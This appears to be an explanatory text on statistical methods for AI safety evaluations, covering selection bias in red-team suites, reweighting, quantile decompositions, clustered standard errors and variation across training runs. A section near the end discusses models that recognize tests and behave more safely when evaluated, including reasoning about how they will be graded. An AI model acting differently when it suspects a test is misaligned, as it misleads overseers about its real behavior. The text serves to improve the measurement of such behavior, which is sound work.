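One source of bias is the randomness of sampling. The hypothetical model A from earlier has a 0.01 probability of giving a harmful output on every prompt. If a team draws one output for each of 100,000 prompts and keeps the roughly 1,000 prompts with harmful outputs, model A's recorded failure rate on this suite is 100 percent. A successor identical to model A would fail on about 1 percent of these prompts, so it would appear to have eliminated 99 percent of the failures. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The team can avoid it by discarding the outputs used for selection and drawing new ones from the old model.

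Generating new outputs for the same prompts does not help when each model fails on different prompts. Model B always fails on a particular 1 percent of prompts, which includes every prompt in the suite, so it fails on the whole suite however often the team repeats the test. If its successor always fails on a different 1 percent, the successor has a failure rate of zero on the suite, although users would receive just as many harmful outputs as before.

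Most real cases lie between these extremes. Suppose the old and new models' scores have the same mean m and the same spread across prompts, and a correlation of ρ. If the relationship is linear, prompts that scored s with the old model will average m + ρ(s − m) with the new one. With a mean of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.6, prompts that scored 0.8 will average 0.6, a fall of 0.2 without any overall improvement.

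OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol on difficult requests, some from real use and others from red-teamers, who try to make models misbehave. If GPT-5.6 Sol's failures helped determine which requests went into the test, selection could account for part of this gain. The improvement may well be real, but a comparison on requests chosen this way cannot establish its size. In the card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI takes the values for earlier models from the latest versions of those models, which suggests that it reruns them. Rerunning would address the effect of random variation in responses, but not the effect of weaknesses specific to one model.

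Weighting by topic or language would not remove either bias, because the team kept the failures within every topic and language. It is better to choose prompts without looking at the answers of the models under comparison. Scale Labs did this for one dataset. Its red-teamers wrote 91.5 percent of the prompts from scratch without targeting any particular model, and the person who selected the final prompts had seen no model responses. Another option is to keep every failure plus a random 5 percent of the other prompts, and give each randomly chosen prompt a weight of 20. The weighted suite then represents the traffic it came from, provided the team scores new outputs from both models.

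### Reweighting to a target mix

If the suite includes every relevant kind of prompt but in the wrong proportions, the team can give more weight to the kinds that are too rare. To set the weights, it needs a sample of prompts from the target population, such as last month's traffic, and must record the same features for them as for the suite. It doesn't need harm scores for the target prompts.

1. Combine the suite's prompts with the target prompts, and estimate the probability p(x) that a prompt with features x comes from the target sample, for example by logistic regression.
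2. Weight each output in the suite by p(x)/(1 − p(x)), and rescale the weights to average 1.
3. Sort each model's scores and find the lowest score at which the cumulative weight reaches a share τ of the total.
4. Subtract the untreated weighted quantile from the treated one.

With only a few categories, each prompt's weight is its category's share of the target divided by that category's share of the suite. In the half-and-half suite, ordinary prompts get a weight of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 and adversarial ones get 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. This weighting lowers the 95th percentile from 0.697 to 0.548. The weights are the same for both models when both answer every prompt, unlike the weights that correct for unequal chances of treatment.

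Half of the twenty invented scores come from multi-turn prompts. Suppose that multi-turn prompts make up only 20 percent of real use. Each multi-turn score then carries 2 percent of the total weight, and each single-turn score carries 8 percent. Five multi-turn scores and one single-turn score are above 0.45, with a combined weight of 18 percent. Including 0.45 itself, a single-turn score, brings the total to 26 percent. The weighted 80th percentile is therefore 0.45, down from 0.52. Multiplying the change in the multi-turn share by the RIF coefficient gives almost the same change, −0.3 × 0.24 = −0.072.

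Unequal weights make the estimate less precise. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw². For 700 prompts split evenly between the two kinds, weights of 1.9 and 0.1 give an effective sample size of about 387. If 95 percent of the 700 prompts were adversarial and the target share were 5 percent, the effective sample size would be about 39.

### Splitting a change into prompt mix and behavior

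When a developer compares logs from two periods, both the prompts and the model may have changed. Suppose a developer launches a filter, and the publicity attracts people who try to defeat it, raising the adversarial share of traffic from 10 to 40 percent. The filter lowers the exceedance rate for adversarial prompts from u² to u³ and has no effect on ordinary ones. The 95th percentile of harm scores in the logs rises from 0.568 to 0.576, so the filter appears to have had no benefit.

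Economists have a standard method for this kind of problem, which Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder introduced for average wages in 1973. Let X̄₀ and X̄₁ be the average characteristics of two groups, and let β₀ and β₁ be the coefficients from a separate regression for each group. The difference between their mean outcomes is

(X̄₁ − X̄₀)β₀ + X̄₁(β₁ − β₀).

The term with X̄₁ − X̄₀ is the composition effect, which comes from differences in the groups' characteristics. The other term is the structure effect, which comes from different outcomes for people with the same characteristics. For harm scores, the composition effect comes from differences in the prompt mix, and the structure effect comes from differences in the model's behavior.

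Firpo, Fortin and Lemieux (2018), in *Decomposing Wage Distributions Using Recentered Influence Function Regressions*, extend the method to quantiles and other statistics. They begin by reweighting the old data to have the new characteristics. This gives a counterfactual quantile q_C, which combines the old behavior with the new prompt mix. The total change is then

q₁ − q₀ = (q₁ − q_C) + (q_C − q₀),

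where q₁ − q_C is the effect of behavior and q_C − q₀ is the effect of the prompt mix. In the example, the old logs need weights of 0.6/0.9 = 0.67 for ordinary prompts and 0.4/0.1 = 4 for adversarial ones, and q_C is 0.672. The table gives the 95th percentile for every combination.

| Behavior | Old mix (10% adversarial) | New mix (40% adversarial) |
|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 0.568 | 0.672 |
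| With the filter | 0.540 | 0.576 |

The change in prompts raised the 95th percentile by 0.104 and the filter lowered it by 0.096, so the two effects nearly cancel in the raw logs.

The filter's effect depends on which mix of prompts the developer uses to measure it. With the old mix, it lowers the 95th percentile by only 0.028, because fewer of the worst outputs come from adversarial prompts. A developer who wants to know what the filter does now should use the new mix. The old mix would be appropriate if the burst of attacks were likely to pass.

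Reweighting alone gives only the two totals. Firpo and colleagues use RIF regressions to divide them among individual characteristics. Let γ₀, γ₁ and γ_C be the RIF regression coefficients in the old data, the new data and the reweighted old data. The effect of the prompt mix is

q_C − q₀ = (X̄₁ − X̄₀)γ₀ + X̄₁(γ_C − γ₀).

The term (X̄₁ − X̄₀)γ₀ is a sum with one part for each characteristic, so a team could see how much of the change came from longer conversations and how much from a different mix of languages. These amounts do not depend on the order in which the characteristics are considered, unlike in methods that change one characteristic after another.

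The remainder, X̄₁(γ_C − γ₀), is the specification error. It arises partly because the relationship between the RIF and the characteristics may not be linear, and partly because the RIF changes when the distribution of scores changes. In the example, the coefficient on adversarial prompts in the old logs is 0.403, so the regression predicts a rise of 0.3 × 0.403 = 0.121. Reweighting gives 0.104, so the specification error is −0.017. With a single yes-or-no characteristic, the relationship is exactly linear, so the whole error comes from using a coefficient for a small change to predict a large one.

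Firpo and colleagues applied the method to the log hourly wages of US men in 1988–1990 and 2014–2016, with about 250,000 observations in each period. The table shows changes in the gaps between percentiles. The reweighting error measures how much the average characteristics in the reweighted data still differ from those in the new data.

| Change in gap between percentiles | Total | Composition | Specification error | Wage structure | Reweighting error |
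|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90th and 10th | 0.125 | 0.090 | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.003 |
| 50th and 10th | −0.075 | 0.038 | −0.010 | −0.105 | 0.002 |
| 90th and 50th | 0.201 | 0.052 | 0.012 | 0.135 | 0.001 |

The specification error for the widest gap is tiny because errors in the two halves of the distribution offset each other. In the upper half, the error is 0.012, which is statistically significant and nearly a quarter as large as the composition effect that the regression explains. Firpo and colleagues recommend always reporting the specification error.

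Skipping the reweighting step also changed some of the conclusions. A simpler decomposition, which compares γ₁ with γ₀ directly, attributes 0.057 of the growth in the widest gap to changes in pay between occupations and 0.015 to changes in the returns to education. With reweighting, the figures are 0.018 and 0.054. They differ because the simpler version counts some of the effect of changes in who the workers are as changes in how employers pay them.

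Dividing the behavior effect among characteristics is less reliable, because the split depends on which category is the baseline. In the filter example, with ordinary prompts as the baseline, the method splits the total of −0.096 into −0.030 for the constant and −0.067 for the adversarial category. With adversarial prompts as the baseline, the constant contributes −0.196 and the ordinary category +0.100. The −0.030 is particularly misleading because the filter had no effect on ordinary prompts. Their average RIF changed only because the overall quantile and density changed.

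A team can see which prompts became safer by comparing exceedance rates at a fixed score within each category. At a score of 0.6, the rate is 2.6 percent in both periods for ordinary prompts and falls from 16 to 6.4 percent for adversarial prompts.

If both models answered the same prompts, the composition effect is zero and there is nothing to decompose.

### Modeling the whole distribution

A further approach estimates the full distribution of scores for each kind of prompt, then averages these distributions over the target prompts. Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Melly (2009), in *Inference on Counterfactual Distributions*, write the counterfactual distribution as

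F_C(y) = ∫ F₀(y | x) dG₁(x),

where F₀(y | x) is the old model's distribution of scores for prompts with features x, and G₁ is the new distribution of features.

Distribution regression is one way to estimate F₀(y | x). The analyst chooses a series of score thresholds and, for each one, fits a regression (such as a logit) for whether a score is at or below it. The analyst then predicts this probability for every target prompt and averages the predictions. The τ-quantile is the score at which the average reaches τ. In the example, with the unfiltered behavior and the new mix, the average probability of scoring above 0.60 is 7.9 percent, above 0.65 is 5.8 percent and above 0.70 is 4.1 percent, so the 95th percentile lies between 0.65 and 0.70.

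RIF regression uses one such regression, at the current quantile, and uses the density to convert a change in the exceedance rate into a change in the score. Distribution regression needs many regressions but gives the new quantile directly from the estimated curve, so it avoids the error from extrapolating a small change. Firpo and colleagues consider the extra computation a drawback when a researcher wants only one quantile, but it would take very little time for a few thousand harm scores.

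Distribution regression and reweighting rest on the same assumptions about the prompts. Chernozhukov and colleagues point out that the two give numerically identical results when both models are saturated, with a separate term for every combination of features. With many features, neither model can be saturated. Reweighting then depends on a good model of which prompts belong to the target population, while distribution regression depends on a good model of the scores. If the two methods give substantially different answers, at least one of these models is wrong.

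With the whole-distribution approach, a team can also test broader claims. Chernozhukov and colleagues construct confidence bands that cover an entire curve with a chosen probability. A team could use these to test whether an intervention lowers the exceedance rate at every threshold, instead of relying on one percentile that may not be representative.

### Large changes and unfamiliar prompts

A RIF regression coefficient describes the effect of a small change in the prompt mix. Rothe (2008), in *Nonparametric Estimation of Distributional Policy Effects*, considers changes of any fixed size. His method also averages conditional distributions over the new characteristics, but it does not assume a particular form for those distributions. It requires that unobserved influences on the outcome be independent of both the old and new characteristics, and that the old data include every kind of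 case in the new population.

*Partial Distributional Policy Effects* (Rothe, 2012) shows that the data determine the effect of changing one feature's distribution if that feature is continuous, but generally give only a range if it is discrete. When a continuous feature such as conversation length changes, each conversation can keep its rank from shortest to longest. With a yes-or-no feature such as whether a prompt is multi-turn, all single-turn prompts are tied. If the multi-turn share rises, the data don't show which single-turn prompts would become multi-turn, and the effect on the tail of harm scores depends on whether those prompts concern recipes or explosives.

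A team must therefore specify the change it has in mind. Martínez-Iriarte and colleagues argue for describing a policy by what it does to the values themselves, because a desired shift in a distribution may be hard to bring about directly. Average conversation length could rise because every user writes more, or because new users arrive who write a lot. These two changes could affect the tail differently even if they produced the same distribution of lengths.

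New prompts may also be worse than existing prompts of the same kind. Martínez-Iriarte (2023), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Unconditional Quantile Effects*, calculates how much worse they could be before a conclusion fails. Let δ be the share of the population that changes category. Let c be the largest gap, at any score, between the actual distribution of outcomes for these cases and the one that existing data predict. The conclusion that the τ-quantile stays at or below a limit L is safe as long as

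c ≤ (F_A(L) − τ)/δ,

where F_A is the predicted distribution of all scores after the change.

Suppose that 5 percent of traffic is adversarial, and that new adversarial prompts replace randomly chosen ordinary prompts amounting to another 4 percent of traffic. If the new adversarial prompts are like the current ones, the 95th percentile of harm scores will rise from 0.548 to 0.564. The developer wants it to stay at or below 0.60. The predicted exceedance rate at 0.60 is 3.77 percent, so F_A(0.60) is 0.9623, and the largest allowable gap between the exceedance rates of new and current adversarial prompts is (0.9623 − 0.95)/0.04, or about 0.31. The current adversarial prompts exceed 0.60 in 16 percent of outputs, so the 95th percentile will stay within the developer's limit as long as the new ones do so in no more than about 47 percent.

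Such a figure is easier to judge than the assumption that the new prompts resemble the old ones. However, Martínez-Iriarte restricts the analysis to quantiles between δ and 1 − δ, so for the 95th percentile the change must involve less than 5 percent of traffic. With a larger change, the new prompts alone could fill the tail.

### What the recorded features leave out

All these adjustments assume that prompts with the same recorded features would receive the same distribution of scores in the suite and in real use. This assumption can fail if the features are too coarse. A label such as "weapons" covers both a student's history question and a disguised request for instructions. Angell and colleagues found that even rewording a single request could change the probability of a harmful answer by orders of magnitude.

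The team can partly test whether the weights omit an important feature by adding more features. If the weighted 95th percentile hardly moves when the weights account for language, length and signs of a jailbreak as well as topic, another feature of the same sort is less likely to matter. Attackers' skill or persistence might still matter, and prompt labels capture these poorly.

Logs can also have scores for only some outputs. Suppose that reviewers score every output that a user reports but only one in 50 of the rest. The scored outputs then overstate the tail, and a filter that changes how often users report outputs will also change which outputs have scores. *Doubly weighted M-estimation for nonrandom assignment and missing outcomes* (Negi, 2020) corrects for this by weighting each observation for treatment and dividing that weight by the probability that the observation has a recorded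 outcome. Here, an unreported output that reviewers scored would count 50 times.

Negi's method allows the probability that an outcome is recorded to differ between treated and untreated cases. It assumes that missing outcomes do not differ systematically from recorded ones among cases with the same treatment status and recorded characteristics. This would be false if reviewers chose outputs because they looked harmful and did not record that judgment.

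### Kinds of prompt missing from the suite

Reweighting cannot account for a kind of prompt that the suite does not contain. If the suite is entirely in English, giving some prompts more weight does not show how the model behaves in Swahili. Rothe notes that one can still calculate meaningful bounds if the missing kinds make up a moderate share of the target.

Suppose the reweighted suite accurately represents 97 percent of traffic and has a 95th percentile of 0.548, as in the first example. Nothing is known about the other 3 percent. If those outputs are all harmless, the overall 95th percentile is 0.544. If they all have the maximum score of 1, they make up 3 of the top 5 percent of outputs, leaving 2 percent for the familiar prompts, and the overall 95th percentile is 0.649. If the suite misses 5 percent of traffic or more, the overall 95th percentile could be as high as 1.

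The suite can miss less traffic when the percentile is higher. Once it misses 1 percent, it can't put an upper limit on the 99th percentile. A team can reduce the missing share by writing new prompts for the largest gaps, or restrict its conclusion to the kinds of prompt it tested.

### Models that recognize tests

Even a representative set of prompts can give misleading results if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Developers now treat this as a limitation of their own evaluations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and tells readers to consider its findings on evaluation awareness. It also has a section on "verbalized metagaming," which is when a model reasons in its written chain of thought about how it will be graded or rewarded. A model could recognize a test without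 writing this down, so a count of such passages may understate how often models recognize tests.

Comparing two models on the same prompts removes this bias only if the models recognize tests equally often and respond in the same way. Suppose that safety training has no effect on behavior in real use, but leads the model to recognize half of the adversarial prompts in the half-and-half suite as tests. On those prompts, it behaves as safely as on ordinary ones. The suite's 95th percentile falls from 0.697 to 0.625, and the team would mistake this drop for a benefit of the training.

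Familiar test prompts can also make a model look less safe than it is. *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, by aithos, compares published safety prompts with paraphrases of different lengths. Mistral, Mistral 3, Claude Haiku 3 and Qwen 2 produced the most violations on the published prompt and similar wordings, and fewer on much shorter or longer paraphrases. The study attributes such blind spots to widely circulated prompts appearing in training data. LLaMA 2 instead produced more violations on longer prompts, whether or not they resembled the published one. *Published safety prompts may create evaluation blind spots*, a forum post about the same study, reports that Claude Sonnet 4's refusals did not vary with wording or length. A developer therefore can't assume that familiarity with a test always biases the result in the same direction.

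The most direct check is to score a random sample of real outputs and compare those scores with the reweighted suite's. In *GPT-5.6*, a commentary on that model's system card, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's shift in emphasis from challenging prompts to production traffic, because for most categories typical performance matters more than whether someone can force a bad answer.

A gap between the suite and real traffic might arise because the suite lacks certain prompts, the recorded features are too coarse, or the model recognizes the test. To separate these explanations, the team can run a sample of real prompts through the same model in its testing setup, with the same system instructions, conversation history and decoding settings. Because the prompts are identical, any difference in scores beyond sampling noise must come from the testing environment. If the scores of the replayed outputs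 match the original ones but those of the reweighted suite do not, the problem is in the suite or its weights.

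## Standard errors when outputs are not independent

A standard error estimates how much a result would vary if a team repeated the evaluation with new prompts and new outputs. The simplest formulas assume that outputs are independent, but outputs often share a prompt, template, judge or training run. As a result, 7,000 outputs may be no more informative than 1,100 independent ones.

| What the outputs share | Problem with the simple formula | Remedy |
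|---|---|---|
| One prompt, answered several times | Standard error too small | Cluster by prompt |
| One template behind several prompts | Standard error too small | Cluster by template |
| The same prompts for both models | Standard error of the difference usually too large | Compare the models prompt by prompt |
| One judge for all outputs | Shared scoring errors do not average out | Compare a sample with human scores |
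| One training run behind all treated outputs | Variation between runs is missing entirely | Repeat the training |

### From the RIF to a standard error

A sample quantile misses the true quantile by roughly the average influence of the sampled outputs. Firpo, Fortin and Lemieux (2009), in *Supplement to “Unconditional Quantile Regressions”*, write this as

q̂_τ − q_τ ≈ (1/N) Σ IF(Y_i; q_τ),

with an error that becomes negligible in large samples. If a sample happens to contain too many scores above the true quantile, the average influence is positive and the sample quantile is too high by about that amount.

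The influence function equals τ/f for a share 1 − τ of outputs and −(1 − τ)/f for the rest, where f is the density at the quantile. Its mean is zero, so its variance is

(1 − τ) · τ²/f² + τ · (1 − τ)²/f² = τ(1 − τ)/f².

The RIF has the same variance as the influence function, because adding a constant changes only the mean. For N independent outputs, the variance of the sample quantile is the variance of the RIF divided by N. Rios-Avila notes that the same approach gives the large-sample variance of any statistic with an influence function. A team can therefore store the RIF values and calculate the standard error of their mean.

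When outputs depend on each other, the variance of their average also includes the covariance of every pair:

Var(q̂_τ) ≈ (1/N²) Σ_i Σ_j Cov(RIF_i, RIF_j).

If different prompts are independent, only pairs from the same prompt matter. The clustered standard error therefore adds up the RIF deviations within each prompt g before squaring them:

SE² = (1/N²) Σ_g [Σ_{i in g} (RIF_i − q̂_τ)]².

Suppose each prompt has ten outputs, the quantile is the 90th percentile and the density there is 0.5. The deviations sum to (1 − 1)/0.5 = 0 for a prompt with one output above the quantile, and to (10 − 1)/0.5 = 18 for a prompt with all ten above it. Squaring the second sum adds 324 to the total, so the standard error grows as the high scores concentrate in fewer prompts. A team that reweights its prompts to match real use multiplies each deviation by the output's weight before summing.

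If several prompts come from one template, g should be the template. Some suites have two overlapping kinds of cluster. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo et al., 2026) used 1,212 prompts, each of which put one of 300 harmful requests into one of 91 jailbreak templates. Two prompts can share a request, a template or neither. The usual solution is to add the variance clustered by template to the variance clustered by request, then subtract the variance clustered by prompt, which the sum counts twice.

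### Repeated outputs to one prompt

If every prompt has m outputs, the clustered variance equals the simple variance multiplied by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between whether one output exceeds the quantile and whether another output to the same prompt does. Dividing the total number of outputs by the design effect gives the effective number of independent outputs.

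With 700 prompts, ten outputs per prompt and a within-prompt correlation of 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.4, so the 7,000 outputs are equivalent to about 1,094 independent ones. If the density at the 90th percentile is 0.5, the standard error of that percentile is √(0.09/1,094)/0.5 = 0.018. The simple formula, which assumes independence, gives 0.007. The table shows other evaluation designs.

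| Prompts | Outputs per prompt | Effective outputs | Standard error of the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 1 | 700 | 0.023 |
| 700 | 10 | 1,094 | 0.018 |
| 700 | 100 | 1,159 | 0.018 |
| 1,400 | 5 | 2,059 | 0.013 |
| 7,000 | 1 | 7,000 | 0.007 |

The second, fourth and fifth designs use the same number of outputs. For estimating a single quantile, adding new prompts helps much more than sampling new answers to existing prompts.

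These figures apply to conclusions about the wider population of prompts. If the team cares only about the 700 prompts in its suite, the choice of prompts adds no uncertainty, and only the variation within prompts remains. The standard error is then √(0.4 × 0.09/7,000)/0.5, or about 0.005. The simple formula's 0.007 is wrong in both cases. Wang criticizes the common practice of running a model several times on the same questions and reporting the spread of its average scores as the only measure of noise. This confuses the two cases, because the spread leaves out the uncertainty about which questions happened to be in the test.

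Researchers were late to use clustered standard errors in language-model evaluation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, observed that they had largely ignored what other scientists knew about analyzing experiments, and gave formulas for clustered standard errors, paired comparisons and sample sizes. Three reading and math tests show how much clustering can affect standard errors.

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Clustered standard error | Simple standard error |
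|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 1.34 | 0.44 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 problems, translated into several languages | 1.62 | 0.86 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.51 | 0.46 |

If clusters within each test are about equal in size, these ratios imply correlations of roughly 0.5 for DROP, 0.3 for MGSM and 0.1 for RACE-H. The 0.6 in the example is therefore rather high for questions that share a passage, but it could be realistic for repeated answers to one prompt, which have more in common.

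Miller's formulas are for average scores. Since the RIF of a mean is the score itself, replacing scores with a quantile's RIF values extends the clustered formula to that quantile. *evalci* (2026) makes such methods easier to use by presenting a Python library for paired and clustered comparisons, built from routines it describes as decades old. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small.

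### Comparing two models on the same prompts

The variance of a difference between two quantiles is

Var(q̂₁ − q̂₀) = Var(q̂₁) + Var(q̂₀) − 2Cov(q̂₁, q̂₀).

A prompt that gets high scores from one model usually gets them from the other too, so the covariance is normally positive and the difference is more precise than it would be with two separate samples. When each prompt has the same number of outputs, the team calculates the standard error by averaging each model's RIF values within each prompt and subtracting the untreated average from the treated one. They then divide the standard deviation of these differences by the square root of the number of prompts. Each model's RIF uses that model's own quantile and density.

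The gain depends on how closely the two models' chances of exceeding their own 90th percentiles agree from prompt to prompt. The table continues the 700-prompt example, again with a density of 0.5.

| Correlation between the models' exceedance probabilities | Standard error of the difference, 1 output per prompt | Standard error of the difference, 10 outputs per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.032 | 0.026 |
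| 0.8 | 0.023 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.006 |

Sampling ten outputs per prompt reduces the standard error of a single quantile only slightly, but it helps much more when comparing similar models. Subtracting one model's result from the other's largely cancels the differences in difficulty between prompts. Most of the remaining noise comes from the randomness of individual outputs, which repeated sampling reduces. Wang reports the same pattern for accuracy. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, two models need to differ by about 11 percentage points for a significant result if the analysis ignores pairing. Pairing and averaging over repeated answers reduce this to between 2 and 4 points.

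Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove randomness from a model's answers, unless the lower temperature is itself of interest, because doing so can turn variation within questions into variation between them. In one example, a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 1. At a temperature of zero, it gets each question either always right or always wrong, and the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4.

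### Is the higher 90th percentile real?

These formulas give a standard error for the rise in Qwen-3.5-4B's 90th percentile after safety alignment, from 0.707 to 0.738 on 700 prompts. The percentiles that Entesari and Fazlyab report imply an average density of 0.68 before alignment and 0.55 after, between the 75th and 95th percentiles. Just above the 90th percentile, the density is about 0.4 in both cases. With a density of 0.5, each percentile has a standard error of √(0.09/700)/0.5 = 0.023, and without pairing their difference has a standard error of 0.032. The rise of 0.031 is about one standard error, and a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.09.

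The evidence that the exceedance rate at 0.4 fell is much stronger. The drop was 8.0 percentage points, about three times its unpaired standard error of 2.6. The data therefore support an improvement in the middle of the distribution but don't settle whether the tail got worse.

Pairing could change this conclusion. The rise would be significant at the 5 percent level if the correlation in exceedance between the two models were above about 0.76. For that, about 55 of the 70 highest-scoring prompts before alignment would have to be among the 70 highest afterwards. Entesari and Fazlyab do not report this overlap, but anyone with the 700 pairs of scores could count it. Without pairing, a study would need about 5,900 prompts to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true rise of this size.

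### The paired cluster bootstrap

The standard error formulas need a density estimate and become awkward when the analysis includes weights or covariates. The bootstrap handles weights and covariates. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple mean but makes an exception for complicated estimators, and RIF regression is a complicated estimator.

1. List the clusters, which are the prompts, or the templates if several prompts share one.
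2. Draw the same number of clusters at random with replacement. Some will appear more than once and others not at all.
3. For each drawn cluster, take all its outputs from both models. A cluster drawn twice counts twice.
4. Repeat the whole analysis on the new sample. For a simple comparison, this means finding both quantiles and subtracting. For a RIF regression, it also includes the weights, the density, the RIF values and the regression.
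5. Record the result, and repeat steps 2 to 4 a few thousand times.

The standard deviation of the recorded results is the standard error, and their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles give a 95 percent confidence interval. Drawing individual outputs instead of clusters would repeat the error in the simple formula, and drawing separate sets of prompts for the two models would lose the benefit of pairing.

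Kaplan used this method to measure changes in a model's behavior after fine-tuning. Two of the test sets contained 30 questions, each in six paraphrases. Kaplan resampled whole questions 10,000 times, so the 180 prompts counted as 30 clusters.

### Uncertainty about the density

Bootstrapping the difference between two sample quantiles requires no bandwidth, but a coefficient from the pooled RIF regression depends on a density estimate, which does require one. Firpo and colleagues show that error in the density estimate causes an error in the coefficient proportional to the coefficient itself.

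In the earlier example with a coefficient of −0.232, the pooled density was 0.358. With 1,400 independent outputs and a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 0.05, the density estimate has a standard error of about 11 percent of its value, which alone gives the coefficient a standard error of about 0.025. For the Qwen-3.5-4B comparison, where the coefficient is about 0.043, the density estimate would contribute a standard error of only about 0.004 at the same bandwidth. A bandwidth that is too wide also biases the density, and the bootstrap doesn't remove this bias because the bias recurs in every resample.

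If the true effect is zero, estimating the density adds no error, so a team that only wants to test for an effect can compare how often each model's scores exceed the pooled quantile. Firpo and colleagues show that the precision of this test also improves faster with sample size than that of the coefficient.

Firpo and colleagues' formula for the test's standard error still includes kernel density estimates. These are needed because the pooled quantile is itself an estimate, and a small error in it affects the two exceedance rates differently if the models have different densities at that quantile. The paired cluster bootstrap avoids density estimation by recomputing the pooled quantile in each bootstrap sample. It also accounts for clustering, unlike the formula, which assumes a random sample.

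For Qwen-3.5-4B, the pooled 90th percentile is about 0.726, estimated by linear interpolation. About 64 of the 700 prompts exceed this value before alignment and about 76 after. If we ignore the pairing by prompt, the standard error of this difference is about 11 prompts, so the increase of about 12 is again about one standard error.

### Checking the procedure on known answers

A team can test its standard errors by comparing a model with itself. It draws two independent sets of outputs from the untreated model, labels one set "treated" and runs the full analysis. The true effect is zero, so if the standard errors are correct, about 5 percent of the 95 percent confidence intervals should exclude zero. Kaplan did this for 40 versions of two models. On questions about whether a model seeks more power or resources than its task needs, two of the 40 intervals excluded zero, which matches the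 expected 5 percent.

However, this check can miss a failure to cluster. When the same model answers the same prompts twice, the differences between prompts cancel. In the example with ten outputs per prompt, the true standard error of the difference is 0.006, but a formula that ignores both clustering and pairing gives 0.010. An analysis using this formula would pass the check, with false alarms in only about 0.2 percent of comparisons. It would still understate the uncertainty for a real intervention that affected prompts unevenly, where the true standard error might be 0.013 or more.

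To expose the problem, the team randomly divides the clusters of prompts into two halves and compares the same model's quantiles between them. With a design effect of 6.4, using the standard error formula that assumes independent outputs would lead to a false positive in about 44 percent of splits.

The opposite check is to plant a shift of known size and see whether the analysis finds it. Suppose the team takes a second set of outputs from the untreated model and gives a random 2 percent of prompts the maximum score of 1. If the density at the 90th percentile is 0.5, this raises the true percentile by about 0.037. Over many repetitions, the estimates should average about that amount, and the share of confidence intervals that exclude zero shows how often the evaluation would detect such a change. As a rule of thumb, Kaplan takes 2.8 standard errors as the smallest change a test will detect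 80 percent of the time. For the unpaired Qwen-3.5-4B comparison, that is about 0.09.

Kaplan planted shifts in the models themselves by fine-tuning them on medical advice that included a known share of harmful answers. This tests more of the process, but the size of the resulting change in behavior isn't known in advance, so planting a change in the scores is better for checking standard errors. Fine-tuning is useful for checking whether the prompts and settings can reveal a problem. When three-quarters of the training answers were harmful, Qwen3.5-9B gave 30 percentage points fewer aligned answers to the questions about power and resources with step-by-step reasoning switched off, but showed no detectable change with it switched on.

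Kaplan also found that results for an unmodified model varied by up to about 3 percentage points between server instances. If a team runs the treated model on one server and the untreated model on another, this difference adds a shared error to all the treated outputs. Running both models side by side avoids this.

### One training run is one observation

Everything so far concerns two particular models. A developer who wants to know whether the new model is safer than the old one can treat both as fixed, and more prompts will eventually give a precise answer. But a claim that a training method makes models safer also covers models that nobody has trained yet. Repeating the training with a different random seed, which might change only the order of the examples, produces a different model, and all outputs from one run share the effects of its seed.

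Let σ be the standard deviation of the 90th percentile of harm scores across training runs. With J treated runs and a fixed untreated model, the variance of the estimated effect is roughly σ²/J plus the variance from prompts and outputs. Suppose σ is 0.02 and the prompts and outputs contribute a standard error of 0.013. With one run, the total standard error is 0.024. Using ten times as many prompts reduces it only to 0.020, and adding more cannot reduce it below σ. Using four training runs, each evaluated on the original prompts, reduces it to 0.016.

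A σ of 0.02 is plausible for small models. Entesari and Fazlyab fine-tuned each of their models with three seeds. Their main results for the two Qwen models include 54 standard deviations of the 90th percentile, one for each combination of model, task and training method. The median is 0.013, but the values range from 0.002 to 0.118, and six are larger than the rise of 0.031 after safety alignment. Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so some of this range is chance. The seeds were for the fine-tuning that followed safety alignment, so these figures don't show how much the alignment itself would vary if repeated.

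Other studies also find variation in average behavior. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* fine-tuned models five times with the same data and settings. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score of a Llama model with one billion parameters ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds. Kaplan found closer agreement between two seeds. Training on entirely harmful data lowered the rate of aligned answers by 12.1 percentage points with one seed and 12.4 with the other, though two runs give little information about the typical spread.

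Chang and colleagues provide the most systematic evidence. They took one-billion-parameter models that other researchers had pretrained on 25 datasets, with three seeds per dataset, and gave each model the same safety training with two seeds. Each of the resulting 150 models answered more than 3,000 jailbreak prompts 20 times. The dataset explained 49 percent of the variance in how often models failed to refuse, the pretraining seed explained 32 percent, and the safety-training seed explained 19 percent. These shares are uncertain (the 95 percent interval for the safety-training seed is 11 to 37 percent), but about half the variation came from chance differences between runs.

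Their results also show why more prompts don't solve the problem. Two models that differed only in the later seed failed on almost the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984 after correction for sampling noise. The correlation doesn't reflect differences in the overall level, which did vary with the seed. If a seed raises or lowers scores on many prompts together, averaging over more prompts doesn't remove the shift. A new pretraining run also changed which prompts worked, lowering the correlation to 0.811. A researcher therefore needs several pretrained models as well as several seeds to claim that a safety method works for models in general.

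### When there is only one treated run

Economists have the same problem when a single state or country adopts a policy. Researchers then have only one estimate from the treated cluster, so its uncertainty is hard to quantify (*Cluster-robust inference with a single treated cluster using the t-test*, 2025). Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich warn in *Inference with few treated units* (2025) that standard methods may be unreliable even when the total sample is large.

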